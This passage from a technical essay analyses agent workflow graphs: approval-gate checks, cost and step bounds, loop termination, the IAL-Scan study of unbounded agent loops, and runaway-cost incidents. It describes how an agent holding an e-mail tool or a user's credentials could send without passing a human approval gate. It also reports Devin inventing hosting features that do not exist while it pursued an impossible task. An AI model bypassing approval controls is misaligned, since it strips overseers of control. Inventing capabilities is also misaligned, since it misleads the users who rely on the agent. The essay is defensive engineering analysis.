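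Bindschaedler and colleagues propose a way to enforce it. The approval becomes a record that includes a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact thing the person approved. A separate component, the commit adapter, holds the only credential for the irreversible action. Before acting, it checks the record against the pending action, the policy version and the path the run took. It can use each decision only once per transaction. If the external service fails, the adapter retries under an identifier derived from the record, so the service can detect a repeat. An insurer could give each letter its own record or treat the 40 letters as one action whose fingerprint covers them all.

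The design convincingly lists what an approval has to specify, but the evidence for it is narrow. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their path check on synthetic plans without cycles and reconstructed approval records from existing data, but didn't compare the design with a working approval system.

### When the graph leaves out an edge

All these tests assume that the template declares every edge. If it omits one, a proof can be invalid, whereas an extra edge can cause a false alarm.

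If `approve` uses an unannotated LangGraph `Command`, the gate test passes simply because the search can't find any route to the sending step. Running the search once with the gates in place guards against this. If it still can't reach the sending step, the graph is missing an edge and the test hasn't proved anything.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, resolve every edge and target they can before the run, leave open which target the run will take, and assume that any edge they can't resolve is unsafe. Similarly, Excel can't determine which changes affect an `INDIRECT` formula, so it recalculates the formula whenever it recalculates the sheet. Both approaches involve some unnecessary work to avoid missing an unsafe edge or a needed recalculation. The code needs reading as well as the drawing of the graph. In one bug that Chen and colleagues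 describe, a `Command` sends the run to `researcher_tool_node`, but the developer had registered the node as `researcher_tools`.

Formats that look static often let the task graph depend on the results of running code. Mitchell (2014), who wrote Shake, noted that Make can insert the output of a shell command into its build file and can include rules that the build itself has produced. He suspected that every applicative build system has some mechanism of this kind. An Airflow file can similarly fetch its list of tasks from a database.

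Switching to a new graph during a run can invalidate the proof even if the old and new graphs both pass. Suppose the old graph drafts a letter, gets approval and sends it. In the new graph, a person approves an outline first, and the agent then drafts the letter and sends it. Both graphs require approval before anything is sent. But a run that pauses just before drafting under the old graph and resumes under the new one will draft and send the letter without any approval. Checking the new graph from its start wouldn't catch this, because the run enters it in the middle. Xavier and colleagues warn that their guarantees may lapse if the graph changes during a run.

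The test also depends on labels that mark which nodes are gates. In LangGraph, Xavier and colleagues' tool identifies gates by the word "human" in the node's name, so it would treat `approve` as an ordinary step and a node called `humanise_tone` as a gate.

### When several nodes run at once

A path visits one node at a time, but a LangGraph run can have many nodes active in the same super-step. The basic argument still holds because each node that runs has an earlier node that triggered it, and following these triggers back leads to the start. This chain is a path in the template, so if every path to the sending node passes through the gate, the gate ran before the sending node.

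Passing the stronger test doesn't guarantee that there are no more sendings than approvals. Suppose `approve` has one edge to `send_letter` and another to a logging node, which also has an edge to `send_letter`. In LangGraph, the approval triggers the first sending, and the log entry triggers a second one a super-step later. The claimant gets two letters, even though the graph passes the test and has no cycle or dynamic fan-out. A scheduler that waits for all incoming edges would run `send_letter` only once on the same graph.

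Whether a node waits for all its incoming edges also affects the simpler test. If `send_letter` has incoming edges from `approve` and from a node that collects attachments, which doesn't depend on the approval, then with the gate deleted the search still reaches `send_letter` through the attachments node and reports a problem. That result is correct for the Python version of Strands Agents but a false alarm for the TypeScript version, which waits for all incoming edges.

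Airflow can produce the opposite error, because some trigger rules allow a task to run after an earlier task has been skipped. If `send_letter` had such a rule, a run could skip the approval task and still send the letter, even though every path in the drawing goes through that task. The reviewer would have to check the trigger rule on `send_letter` before trusting the result.

Chen and colleagues therefore record how each framework schedules its nodes and merges their updates, and apply their checks under those rules. Of the 783 reported workflow bugs they collected from 13 frameworks, only about a quarter can be detected from the nodes and edges alone. The others depend on details such as whether an input is mandatory or how a shared slot combines parallel writes. The reports came from the frameworks' own issue trackers, so the proportion may differ in the graphs that users write.

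Parallel steps inside a loop are especially hard to analyze. Chen and colleagues define two nodes as possibly concurrent if no path leads from either one to the other. Suppose two drafting nodes run in parallel, both write to `letter`, and a failed check sends the run back to both. A path then leads from each drafting node through the check to the other. Taken literally, the definition rules out the two nodes running at the same time, even though they do so in every round.

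### When one node can do almost anything

The proof about the claim letter covers only the `send_letter` node, so it holds for all letters only if no other node can send one. If the drafting node is an agent with an e-mail tool, it can e-mail the claimant before the check and the gate, even though the run follows a path the graph allows.

A reviewer should therefore apply the gate test to every node that has the means to send, whatever its name. The reviewer can start with the list of tools, but credentials matter more. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that coding agents typically run terminal commands with access to the user's own credentials, so such an agent could bypass the commit adapter. *PolicyGuide* puts a separate authorization node before each tool that changes data, though according to its instructions the guide can enforce only what the graph contains.

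At the extreme is the design that many agents use. Wei (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, describes the *agent loop*, in which a model reads everything that has happened so far and chooses the next action, again and again. Of the 70 open-source agent projects that Wei surveyed, 42 work this way. Drawn as a task graph, the loop has two nodes:

START → model ⇄ tools, and model → END

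The graph is finite, declares all its edges, and can be read quickly by a reviewer. It is enough to prove that every tool call follows a model call and that a run ends only after a final model call. It does not determine the order in which the tools are used. If the four tools list files, read a file, ask for approval and send a letter, a run that uses them in that order goes through the same two nodes as a run that sends a letter immediately. Ten tool calls, made one at a time, can come in 4¹⁰ (1,048,576) different sequences, all of which follow the same path through the graph.

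Drawing each tool as its own node shows the reviewer the four possible actions but doesn't make the agent any safer. Every tool leads back to the model, and the model can go to any tool, so deleting the approval tool still leaves a path to sending. The test fails, this time because the agent really can send without approval. Only an instruction in the prompt puts approval before sending, and the model may not follow it.

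Wei proposes replacing the loop with a DAG that stays fixed for each version of the plan, to make the dependencies between steps explicit. The design has not yet been implemented or tested in experiments. It would also give up some of the flexibility that makes the loop attractive when the next step depends on the result of the last one.

A less drastic change is to move sending out of the loop. The model can list files, read them and redraft the letter any number of times. When it stops, the run goes to a human gate and then to a node that holds the only credential for sending. The gate test passes again, whatever the model does inside the loop. The reviewer can still judge everything else in the loop only from the list of tools and their permissions.

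## How many steps a run can take

The search for a path around the gate visits each node once, so it takes the same time whether a letter needs one draft or a thousand, and it doesn't show how long a run can be. A reviewer who also wants to know what a run could cost has to count its steps, and some counts are much easier to get than others.

### Paths and histories

A run can take two paths through a two-way branch whose arms rejoin. If *b* such branches follow one another and their outcomes are independent, the graph has 2ᵇ paths. Ten branches give 1,024 paths, and twenty give more than a million. But if all ten branches test the same condition, only two of the 1,024 paths can occur.

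Loops multiply the possibilities faster. Suppose each round of a loop takes one of *m* alternatives, and the loop can stop after any round up to a maximum of *R*. The number of possible histories is

m + m² + … + mᴿ = (mᴿ⁺¹ − m) / (m − 1)

A loop that chooses among three alternatives in each round and runs for one to 10 rounds has 88,572 possible histories. If it can run for up to 20 rounds, it has over five billion, which is too many to test.

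But no history in the first case is longer than 10 rounds, and a reviewer can find the longest possible run without listing every history. A computer can find the longest path in a DAG in time proportional to the size of the graph, but a graph with a loop has no longest path until someone caps the number of iterations.

### Counting the claim letter

A claim with *n* files and *k* drafts takes *n* + 2*k* + 3 node runs, as before. Because the readings share a super-step, the other total is smaller:

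super-steps = 2k + 4

Forty files and three drafts take 49 node runs in 10 super-steps.

By default, LangGraph limits a run to 10,007 super-steps. A run with k drafts takes 2k + 4 super-steps, so it can finish with at most 5,001 drafts, however many files there are.

Even for a single loop, it can be hard to convert super-steps into model calls. According to a reply in *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, some of the functions that developers attach to LangChain's ready-made agent become nodes and use up super-steps. With a limit of 50, an agent without such functions can make 25 model calls. If one function runs before each call and another after it, the maximum falls to 12, so adding two functions that only write logs could roughly halve the number of calls a run can make.

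### From steps to money

In the claim letter, only reading, drafting and checking call a model. If every call costs *p*, then

cost = p × (n + 2k)

At an illustrative price of $0.02 per call:

| Files | Drafts | Super-steps | Model calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 | 10 | 46 | $0.92 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 10 | 3,006 | $60.12 |
| 40 | 5,001 | 10,006 | 10,042 | $200.84 |

All three runs stay within LangGraph's default limit.

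*λ_A* (2026), a paper on a formal language for composing agents, gives a simpler bound on cost: the maximum number of rounds times the price of the most expensive call. For example, 20 rounds at $0.01 cost at most $0.20. This bound holds if each round makes one paid call. If each round makes two, one to draft and one to check, 20 rounds could cost up to $0.40.

Assuming a flat price per call also underestimates the cost, because providers usually charge by the token and prompts grow. The prompt for each draft of the claim letter includes all the notes. For a claim with 3,000 files and a 300-token note on each, that is 900,000 tokens per draft, which may be too long for the model, and 2.7 million tokens for three drafts.

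Agents that keep their whole history in the prompt have a similar problem. *Total Cost of Agency* (2026) considers a chain of *d* steps in which every step rereads all the earlier outputs. If an output has τ tokens on average, the rereading adds up to

τ × d(d − 1) / 2

If each step rereads every earlier output, ten steps reread 45 outputs and a hundred steps reread 4,950, about 110 times as many. Keeping only the most recent few outputs makes the growth roughly linear. The paper's experiments cover only that restricted case, but the counts for full rereading follow from arithmetic.

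### Fan-outs inside fan-outs

Suppose a claim has 40 e-mails, each e-mail has 40 attachments, and each attachment has 40 pages. If every item gets its own node run, there are 40 + 1,600 + 64,000 = 65,640 node runs, which LangGraph could execute in three super-steps.

Crossed lists multiply in the same way. Three lists at Airflow's default maximum of 1,024 items have 1,073,741,824 combinations.

The worst case is a node that starts more copies of itself. If each run uses `Send` to start two more, then *s* super-steps contain 2ˢ − 1 node runs. LangGraph's old limit of 25 super-steps would allow 33,554,431 node runs, though the machine would probably run out of memory first.

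### How caps combine

The maximum step counts of two capped parts of a job add when the parts run one after the other and multiply when one runs inside the other. For example, if a job that produces a claim letter handles at most 100 files with one model call each, then writes at most five drafts with two calls each, it makes at most 110 model calls.

Suppose the person at the gate can reject a letter and send it back to drafting, and that each rejection resets the draft counter. The inner loop still stops after five drafts, but the outer loop can restart it any number of times, so the total has no maximum. If the author allows three rejections, the drafting loop can run four times and produce 20 drafts, compared with five if the counter never reset. If every model call can also take three attempts, the maximum becomes (100 + 2 × 20) × 3 = 420 calls.

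The outermost loop may be outside the graph. If a scheduler restarts a run that hits its cap, two retries triple the maximum number of steps. *FAOPs* (2026), a paper on a formal notation for agent workflows, defines a bounded workflow in a way that requires a finite maximum for every loop, including loops in error handlers and in any workflow that this one calls. Each action needs an enforceable limit on its time and cost, and a loop that uses up its rounds must lead to bounded handling or an explicit failure. The paper proves that every run of such a workflow finishes or reports failure within a computable budget.

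The proof assumes that the limits work as declared. As *FAOPs* notes, a local timeout does not limit the cost of a remote operation that keeps running. An insurer's program might stop waiting for an answer after a minute while the provider keeps generating and charging for it.

In a LangChain forum post, *How do subgraphs and recursion_limit interact?*, a user asks whether an outer graph's limit includes the super-steps of a graph nested inside it. The thread has no answer. If each graph had its own limit of 10,007 super-steps, and the outer graph entered the inner one at every super-step, a run could take up to about 100 million super-steps.

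A concurrency cap alone limits only the speed of a run, but combined with a time limit it also limits the total number of steps. If each reading takes ten seconds, a run that does 16 at a time for ten minutes can't exceed 960 readings, though a faster model would raise that limit.

GraphARC, a small open-source tool built on LangGraph, has a model propose an acyclic graph, then checks the graph's worst-case token use against the remaining budget before anything runs. In the project's example, a search may use up to 500 tokens and an edit up to 2,000, with 100,000 available for the whole job. The developer supplies the worst-case figures, so if they are too low, the check can approve a graph that could exceed the budget.

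### Loops that have to end

To prove that a loop ends, a reviewer needs a *ranking function*, a quantity that falls every round and can't fall forever. In the simplest form, a function *f* assigns a non-negative whole number to each state of the job, and every round lowers that number by at least one. The loop can then run at most *f*(initial state) times.

For a loop with a maximum of five drafts, *f* is the number of drafts left. *f* can also be a quantity already present in the task, rather than a counter added to limit the loop. Suppose an agent interviews witnesses to a train accident for an insurer, and each witness may name others. The queue of names can grow, so its length can't serve as a ranking function. But if every witness must be on a list of 200 passengers and the agent never interviews anyone twice, the number of passengers not yet interviewed falls with each interview, so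 there can be at most 200 interviews.

A quantity that falls each round doesn't by itself prove that a loop will end, since one that halves each round never reaches zero. *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (2026), which uses language models to suggest ranking functions for ordinary programs, gives an example of a candidate that looks right but can drop below zero. A separate checker therefore has to verify each suggestion.

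For nested loops, the quantity can be a pair, such as (rejections left, drafts left), compared by the first number and then, if those are equal, by the second. A rejection lowers the first number and may reset the second. If it always resets the second to five, the reviewer can calculate a maximum. If the person at the gate can type in any number of further drafts, the loops still end, because the rejections run out and so does each batch of drafts. But nobody can say beforehand how many drafts there will be, so a proof that a run ends doesn't necessarily give a maximum number of steps.

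Many agents stop when the model signals that it has finished. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) surveys how 17 agent frameworks decide when to stop. In the development kits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, the loop ends when the model replies without calling a tool. Anthropic's also has a cap on turns. Without a cap, this rule provides neither a counter nor a ranking function, because nothing forces the model to get closer to such a reply. The number of faults in a draft is not a suitable ranking function, because fixing one fault can introduce two others.

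*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) describes a loop that can stop early based on signals about the drafts. Its authors discarded a claim that the drafts must converge, and their proof that the loop ends uses only the maximum number of rounds.

Even if a good model finishes most runs quickly, the average length of a run is a bad guide to where the cap should be. As an invented example, suppose 999 claims in 1,000 are ordinary, and each of their drafts has an independent 30% chance of failing the check. They need about 1.4 drafts each. The remaining claim lacks a document that the letter must cite, so every draft fails. Under LangGraph's default limit, that one claim would take about 5,000 drafts, more than three times as many as the other 999 together. A cap of ten drafts would stop it early and would cut off only about six ordinary claims in a million.

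### A verifier that rejects unbounded loops

Linux lets administrators load small programs, called eBPF or BPF programs, into the kernel, the core of the operating system, to filter network traffic or record events. A program that looped forever there could hang the machine, so a component called the verifier examines each program before it loads and rejects any that it can't prove safe and certain to end.

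The verifier used to accept only acyclic programs. The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* still describes a first step that checks for a DAG and disallows loops. Programmers got round this by having the compiler replace a ten-round loop with ten copies of its body. According to eBPF Docs' *Loops in BPF*, the verifier has accepted loops since Linux 5.3 if it can establish that they end, generally by simulating each round. It also follows both sides of a branch when either is possible, and eBPF Docs' *Verifier* gives the limit on all this work as a million instructions. The number of paths therefore matters here in a way it didn't for the gate test, which ignored the conditions.

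eBPF Docs illustrate a common mistake with a loop that scans a network packet. The loop's maximum is the packet's length, which can be as high as 65,535. With a body of 20 instructions, the verifier would have to examine 1.3 million. The remedy is a line that reduces any length above 100 to 100. The program can then pass, but it no longer looks at the rest of a longer packet. The length of a packet, like the number of files in a claim, is unknown until it arrives, and the extra line gives the reviewer a maximum anyway.

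For longer loops, Linux provides the function `bpf_loop`, which runs a piece of code up to 2²³ times, or about 8.4 million. The function guarantees that the loop ends, so the verifier doesn't have to simulate every round. *Iterators*, a later addition, more explicitly separate checking that the rounds are safe from ensuring that the loop ends. The verifier checks rounds until another one would add nothing new to what it has already covered, at which point any number of further rounds is also safe. The iterator's own rules ensure that the items run out.

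A run that is guaranteed to end can still take so long that the guarantee is nearly useless in practice. One `bpf_loop` inside another can run for up to 2⁴⁶ rounds, which would take more than 19 hours at a billionth of a second each. *Re-thinking termination guarantee of eBPF*, a Virginia Tech thesis, argues that the verifier's guarantee doesn't protect a system from extraordinarily long runs, and proposes estimating running times as well.

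*SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier* (Zingerman, 2026) presents work in progress on a quicker method that amounts to finding a ranking function. If a counter starts at 0, rises by 1 each round and must stay below 1,000, the verifier can work out the maximum directly. In the simplest cases, it then visits the loop twice instead of a thousand times. The method works only if every route through the loop's body changes the counter by the same amount. A loop that sometimes adds 1 and sometimes 2 also ends, but the analysis treats its counter as unknown.

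Zingerman tested the change on 6,705 programs. Of the 382 that had taken the most work to verify, 89 took less than half as much work as before. But 38 programs that used to pass now failed, so even an improved check can reject working code.

These rejections create extra work for programmers. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports 72 changes in three open-source projects where developers had to alter safe programs so the verifier would accept them. In 27 of them, the developers split or simplified a program that exceeded the verifier's limits. The developers of BMC, a cache that conceptually needs two eBPF programs, had to write seven and restrict the size of the data it could handle.

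Those figures come from a search for workarounds by researchers proposing a replacement for the verifier. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives a more favourable picture. Its authors reproduced 235 rejections and traced 191 to bugs in the programs. The other 44 programs had correct source code, but only 12 of those cases required a fix to the verifier itself. Most of the bugs concerned memory and pointers, and none of the study's 12 categories is about loops. Neither collection shows how often the verifier rejects a safe program in ordinary use. Zheng and colleagues confirm that rejections are hard to act on, since 47% of them returned the same general error code.

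An agent framework could use a much simpler rule and require a stated maximum for each loop and fan-out, as AgentEvolver's workflow language does. The framework wouldn't have to simulate anything, and an author could comply by writing a number. Choosing a good number is harder, but a reviewer can at least see a bad one.

### What a cap leaves behind

Linux could instead let any BPF program start and kill it if it runs too long. Alden (2025) explains in *A possible path for cancelable BPF programs* that this is difficult because the program may hold a lock, which keeps other code away from some data, and killing the program would leave the lock in place. A reader of the article objected that releasing the lock automatically is also risky, because the program might be halfway through changing the data.

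Rex, the system that Jia and colleagues built, does use a timer. If time runs out while the program is inside one of the kernel's own functions, Rex waits for that function to return, then releases whatever the program holds and removes the program. In *bpf*, a message to a Linux mailing list, Dwivedi (2025) discusses fellow developer Alexei Starovoitov's idea for a different approach. A cancelled program would switch to a version of itself in which loops end early and requests for new resources fail, so that it soon reaches its normal exit and cleans up after itself.

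Agents also need to stop at a safe point. LangGraph's recursion limit takes effect between super-steps, so it doesn't interrupt a node halfway. The caller normally gets an error instead of the work so far, but if the developer has turned on checkpoints, the caller can continue from the saved state with a higher limit.

Saving a run's state doesn't undo what the run has already done outside the program. Suppose an agent has to send letters to 40 people, one per round, and a cap stops it after 25 rounds. Fifteen people have no letter, and restarting the job from the beginning would send the other 25 a second one. Similarly, if a cap stops a run after it pays a claim but before it records the payment, the next run could pay the claim again.

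A cap can stop a loop with work unfinished, and someone may later repeat that work, so each step inside the loop should be safe to repeat or undo. *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) gives a suitable test, which it uses to decide whether a step can start early on a guess at its input and have its result thrown away if the guess is wrong. The step must have no outside effects, be able to happen twice safely, or be able to hold its effects back until a later point of commitment. Sending an e-mail or charging a card normally fails the test. LangChain recommends idempotency keys, which are identifiers that let an outside service recognize a repeated request and ignore it.

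The claim letter's drafting loop is fine in this respect, because reaching the cap on drafts leaves only an unsent letter. A cap on the whole run is less predictable. The claim with 40 files and three drafts takes 49 node runs, the last of which sends the letter. With a cap of 48, the run would stop after a person had read and approved the letter but before it was sent.

The loop can avoid this by checking the budget before it starts another round. One more round needs four node runs, for drafting, checking, approval and sending. If fewer than four remain, the routing function should hand the claim to a colleague. LangGraph supports this check for super-steps with its `RemainingSteps` value. LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* explains that a graph can read this value during the run, so that it leaves the loop and returns its state before the limit causes an error.

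## Unbounded loops found in real projects

Some published agent projects contain loops that no limit stops. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched 6,549 open-source Python projects with IAL-Scan, a static analyser for infinite agentic loops (IALs). It raised 74 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects, by reading the code.

Between them, the projects use eight agent frameworks, including LangGraph, and each project has at least one star on GitHub. Hou and colleagues left out tutorials, isolated examples and the frameworks themselves. Because the minimum was only one star, the collection probably includes many programs that hardly anyone runs.

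A loop on their list is faulty because nothing guarantees that it will end. It may still end quickly on almost every run, so the word "infinite" is a little misleading.

### How IAL-Scan looks for a missing limit

IAL-Scan translates a project's code into a list of facts, such as model calls, tool calls, loops, changes to stored data and limits. It needs a description of each framework because a call like `add_edge` can create a loop even though it doesn't look like one. It then joins the facts into a graph of what can lead to what, including retries after an error and agents that call each other.

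In that graph, the tool finds every group of nodes that can all reach one another, since any repetition must happen inside such a group. It keeps a group if a run can reach it and if repeating it costs money or makes the stored data grow. It drops ordinary loops, such as those that page through search results.

Next, IAL-Scan identifies what controls whether the loop repeats. This can be a counter, a model's output, a tool's result, an error or something outside the program. In the claim letter example, the checking model's verdict controls the drafting loop. The drawing shows an arrow out of that loop, but IAL-Scan doesn't count it as a limit because the verdict might never select it.

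The last test is whether a limit covers the whole repeated path. If the checker is an agent capped at ten turns and each failed check starts a new draft, every check ends but the drafting can continue forever. Hou and colleagues give a similar example, where a cap on an inner agent doesn't cover the evaluation loop around it. A limit covers a loop only if the remaining allowance is a ranking function, meaning that it falls every round and never goes back up.

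Chen and colleagues found caps that fail this test in two other projects. In one, the count of a subagent's failures reset to zero whenever the program wrapped the subagent again, so it never reached the cap. In the other, the code that checked the number of steps could never run. The maintainers fixed both. A reviewer who checked only that a cap existed would probably have missed both bugs.

### Retries, tool requests and conversations

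Hou and colleagues sort the 68 loops into six patterns:

| Pattern | What repeats | Loops | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | An error or a rejected answer leads back to the same call | 17 | 10 |
| Tool requests | The model runs again as long as it asks for tools | 16 | 11 |
| Multi-agent chat | Agents answer each other with no limit on turns | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow loop | A route in the workflow leads back to an earlier step | 9 | 8 |
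| Message re-entry | Messages re-enter the agent and start it again | 7 | 2 |
| Runner, delegation or evaluator | One agent's result makes another run again | 5 | 4 |

Some loops have more than one cause. A tool's result triggers the retry in 28 loops, a model's output determines when to stop in 26, and 23 have no exit. In 19, the stored messages or other data grow with each round.

Only 21 of the 68 have a workflow cycle listed as a cause. Most of the others are probably in ordinary code or in messages between agents, where a drawing of the task graph would not show them.

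LiteRAG, a small project on the list, has a typical retry loop. Its planner prompts a model for a plan and tries to parse the reply. If parsing fails, the code discards the error and prompts the model again. It also prompts again if a later step rejects the parsed plan. Neither kind of retry has a limit, so a model that keeps making the same formatting mistake would keep receiving the same request.

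### A wrapper that repeats while the model asks for tools

Bisheng, another project on the list, has its loop in a *wrapper*, code that makes a model from the company Moonshot look like any other LangChain model. In simplified form:

```python
finish = None
while finish is None or finish == "tool_calls":
    reply = call_model(messages)
    finish = reply.finish_reason
    for call in reply.tool_calls:
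        if call.name == "$web_search":
            messages += [reply, tool_message(call)]
        else:
            break                  # leaves the for loop only
return reply
```

When the model outputs a web search call, the wrapper adds two messages to the history and calls the model again with the longer history. The wrapper returns only when the model's output contains no tool calls.

Hou and colleagues point out that `break` leaves the inner loop but not the outer one. This seems to create a worse problem than repeated searches, because one ordinary tool request could be enough to start an unbounded loop. If the model requests a customer lookup instead of a search, `break` skips the request, `finish` still equals "tool_calls", and the wrapper calls the model again with the same messages. The rest of the program never receives the request and can't run the lookup, so the model will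 probably request it again.

The rest of the program treats each call to the wrapper as a single model call, so a cap that counts wrapper calls would count one, however many requests Moonshot charges for.

### An endless loop inside one node

NVIDIA publishes a virtual assistant for customer service as a model for other developers to build on. Its loop handles empty replies, and looks roughly like this:

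```python
async def __call__(self, state, config):
    while True:
        reply = await ask_model(state["messages"])
        if reply.tool_calls or reply.content:
            return {"messages": reply}
        state = {**state, "messages": state["messages"]
                 + [("user", "Respond with a real output.")]}
```

If the model returns neither text nor a tool request, the function adds a correction to the messages and tries again, with no maximum.

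The function is almost certainly a LangGraph node, because it takes the shared state and a configuration and returns an update to one slot of the state, as the claim letter's nodes do. Hou and colleagues print the function but not the line that would add it to a graph.

If the function containing this loop is a node, the graph shows one box with no arrow back to itself. All the rounds happen within one super-step, so they don't count toward LangGraph's recursion limit, and lowering that limit from 10,007 to 25 wouldn't affect the loop. The saved state wouldn't show the rounds either, because the function returns only the final reply and discards the corrections. An investigator would need a log of the model calls to see the rounds.

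The loop would normally end after a round or two. It becomes expensive if the empty replies have a lasting cause, such as a filter that removes every answer about a certain product. The messages then grow until they exceed the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in, and the resulting error ends the run. If each correction adds ten tokens to a short conversation, a window of 200,000 tokens fills after about 20,000 rounds, by which time the model has processed about two billion tokens of input. Replacing `while True` with a loop limited to three rounds would remove the problem.

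### Why LangGraph's default cap didn't clear every project

LangGraph accounts for 23 of the 68 loops, more than any other framework, even though it caps every run by default and IAL-Scan treats a framework's default cap as sufficient. Hou and colleagues don't explain this. One reason may be that, as in the NVIDIA case, a cap on super-steps can't limit a loop inside a node.

A loop outside the graph would escape too, for example in a program that starts the graph again whenever the result is unsatisfactory.

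Developers can also raise the cap until it gives little protection, and IAL-Scan has a separate label for weak limits. LangChain tells developers whose runs reach the cap unexpectedly that they probably have a cycle, and then shows how to raise the cap to 1,000. In the forum thread *How to set recursion_limit for create_agent (v1)?*, UK59 reported an agent that had stopped at the old default of 25, and a reply gave the setting for 50. Raising the cap this way is the right fix for a long job, but it doubles the cost of a faulty loop.

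The rule about default caps probably also excludes some expensive loops. Under that rule, the claim letter's drafting loop counts as capped, even though LangGraph's default cap allows about 5,000 drafts.

### How far to trust the count

The 47 projects in which the researchers confirmed a fault are about 0.7% of those searched. The share that actually contain a fault could be a good deal higher.

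The static part of IAL-Scan marked 340 possible loops in 264 projects. A language model, GPT-5.5, then examined each one and discarded 266, leaving the 74 alerts. Without that filter, by the researchers' count, the tool would have raised 272 false alarms along with the 68 real faults, so four in five alarms would have been false.

The count of 272 is correct only if the model discarded no real faults. Hou and colleagues describe a manual review of the 74 alerts, but not of the 266 discarded candidates. When they ran the filter twice more on the same 340 candidates, it kept only 64 and then 60 of the 68 confirmed faults, so the first run probably discarded a few real faults too. Other models did worse, and the weakest kept 41.

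This variation also makes it hard to interpret part of the ablation, in which researchers remove one component at a time to see what each contributes. Removing the framework descriptions had a clear effect, raising false alarms from 6 to 215. Without the test for coverage by a limit, the static part marked 365 candidates instead of 340, and the final alerts included 60 real faults instead of 68. But removing a test shouldn't make the static part miss anything, and an unchanged IAL-Scan also fell to 60 on its third run. The coverage test is the most original idea in the design, yet it removed only 25 candidates, so the language model seems to make many of the judgments about limits.

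To look for missed faults, the researchers gave the same 264 projects to a coding agent and to a model that read files one at a time. These raised alerts at 239 places that IAL-Scan had not reported, and manual review confirmed seven as real faults. IAL-Scan had found 68 of the 75 known faults in those projects, so its recall, the share of all faults that it finds, was at most 91% there. Its recall across the whole collection is unknown because nobody ran a second method on the other 6,285 projects.

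The six false alarms among the 74 show why limits are hard to find by reading code. All six loops had a limit, but it was set elsewhere, for example in a counter outside the loop or in a framework's default setting.

"Confirmed" here means that two researchers read the code and agreed that a costly path could repeat without a strong limit. They agreed independently on about 95% of the alerts and settled the rest by discussion. They don't report triggering any of the loops or hearing from the projects' maintainers. Their finding that 65 of the 68 could run up model costs is based on reading the code rather than on billing records.

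A loop that always stops in ordinary use could still run indefinitely under attack. Hou and colleagues assume an attacker who can't change the program but can send it documents and requests. For instance, a claimant could submit a file whose contents make every draft fail its check. Hou and colleagues didn't test such an attack.

### The $47,000 bill

The evidence for actual runaway loops comes from people's accounts of their own systems, and the best-known account has changed in the retelling. *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* (Anhaia) traces it to a Medium post that the news site Tech Startups picked up in November 2025. *The AI Agent That Cost $47,000 While Everyone Thought It Was Working* (Okodi) identifies the engineer who shared it as Teja Kusireddy.

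ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) summarizes an account of four LangChain agents that researched market data for users. One agent asked another for help, the second asked the first to clarify, and the two kept doing this for 11 days before anyone noticed. The system had no maximum number of rounds and no spending alert.

The weekly costs in these accounts are $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, totaling $25,658. Okodi attributes the remaining $21,342 of the $47,000 to infrastructure that the original account didn't itemize, while Anhaia describes the whole $47,000 as spending on model calls. Okodi, Anhaia and ZenML don't reproduce any invoices or logs. ZenML warns that the original author was also promoting GetOnStack, a platform meant to prevent such failures. Okodi is building a monitoring product too.

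Other details are even less certain. ZenML says the loop went undetected, but TinyFish says the team could watch it and couldn't stop it from code. Chen and colleagues, who cite Anhaia, write that a bounded run should have cost less than $50. Anhaia's post gives $50 only as an example of a spending cap that would have stopped the loop early.

Chen and colleagues also present the incident as a short LangGraph program in which a `verify` node always leads back to an `analyze` node. Okodi calls those roles illustrative, and Anhaia notes that the Medium post doesn't name any. The LangGraph program has no way out of its loop, so a simple check of the graph would find the fault before the run. In ZenML's summary, however, the agents chose to send each other questions, and either could presumably have sent an answer instead, so a check for a missing exit might well have passed that system. A check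 for a missing limit, such as IAL-Scan's, would have been more likely to find the fault, and 14 of IAL-Scan's confirmed loops are unlimited conversations between agents.

Two agents plausibly questioned each other for days, but the $47,000 figure comes from one company, and the published breakdown supports only a little over half of it.

### Devin's day on an impossible task

Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025), in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, describe their own tests of Devin, a programming agent from Cognition. They asked it to put several applications into a single deployment on Railway, a hosting service. Railway doesn't support this, but Devin spent more than a day trying different approaches and inventing features that Railway doesn't have.

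The Railway task was one of 20 given to Devin, which completed three and failed 14. Husain and colleagues rated it "inconclusive" because the request was impossible. They give no cost or log, and don't say what ended the attempt.

Chen and colleagues write that Devin "lacked a halting condition" and used up its budgets for computing and model calls. Husain and colleagues mention neither problem. In another of their tasks, Devin got stuck while collecting papers from Google Scholar and then "went to sleep", so it had some way of stopping, at least in that run.

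Anhaia recommends stopping an agent when it sends a tool the same input twice. This check might have caught the two agents that kept repeating the same exchange, but it could easily have missed Devin, which tried one approach after another. A limit on time or money would have worked in both cases.

### A cap that worked, and runs that grew wider

buntybox's *burned 583k tokens on a single goal* describes a smaller failure at first hand. A browser agent was creating a GitHub account when the site e-mailed it a verification code. The agent had no idea where to find the code, so it clicked around the page, went back and forward, and repeated the same actions until it reached its step limit. The goal used 583,000 tokens. The cap didn't make the agent any more capable, but it ended the run without anyone having to notice a bill.

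The evidence is weaker for a "recursion loop" in Claude Code that freeCodeCamp's *How to build a production safe agent loop* reports secondhand. It is said to have cost between $16,000 and $50,000 in five hours in July 2025. Even the lower figure is $3,200 an hour, compared with about $180 an hour for $47,000 spread over 11 days. A single chain of model calls would be unlikely to cost that much per hour, so if the figures are right, many agents were probably running at once. That would make this a runaway fan-out as much as a loop.

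IAL-Scan only looks for cycles, so it can't show how common runaway fan-outs are. A claim with 3,000 files can become expensive without a loop, and the tool would not report it.

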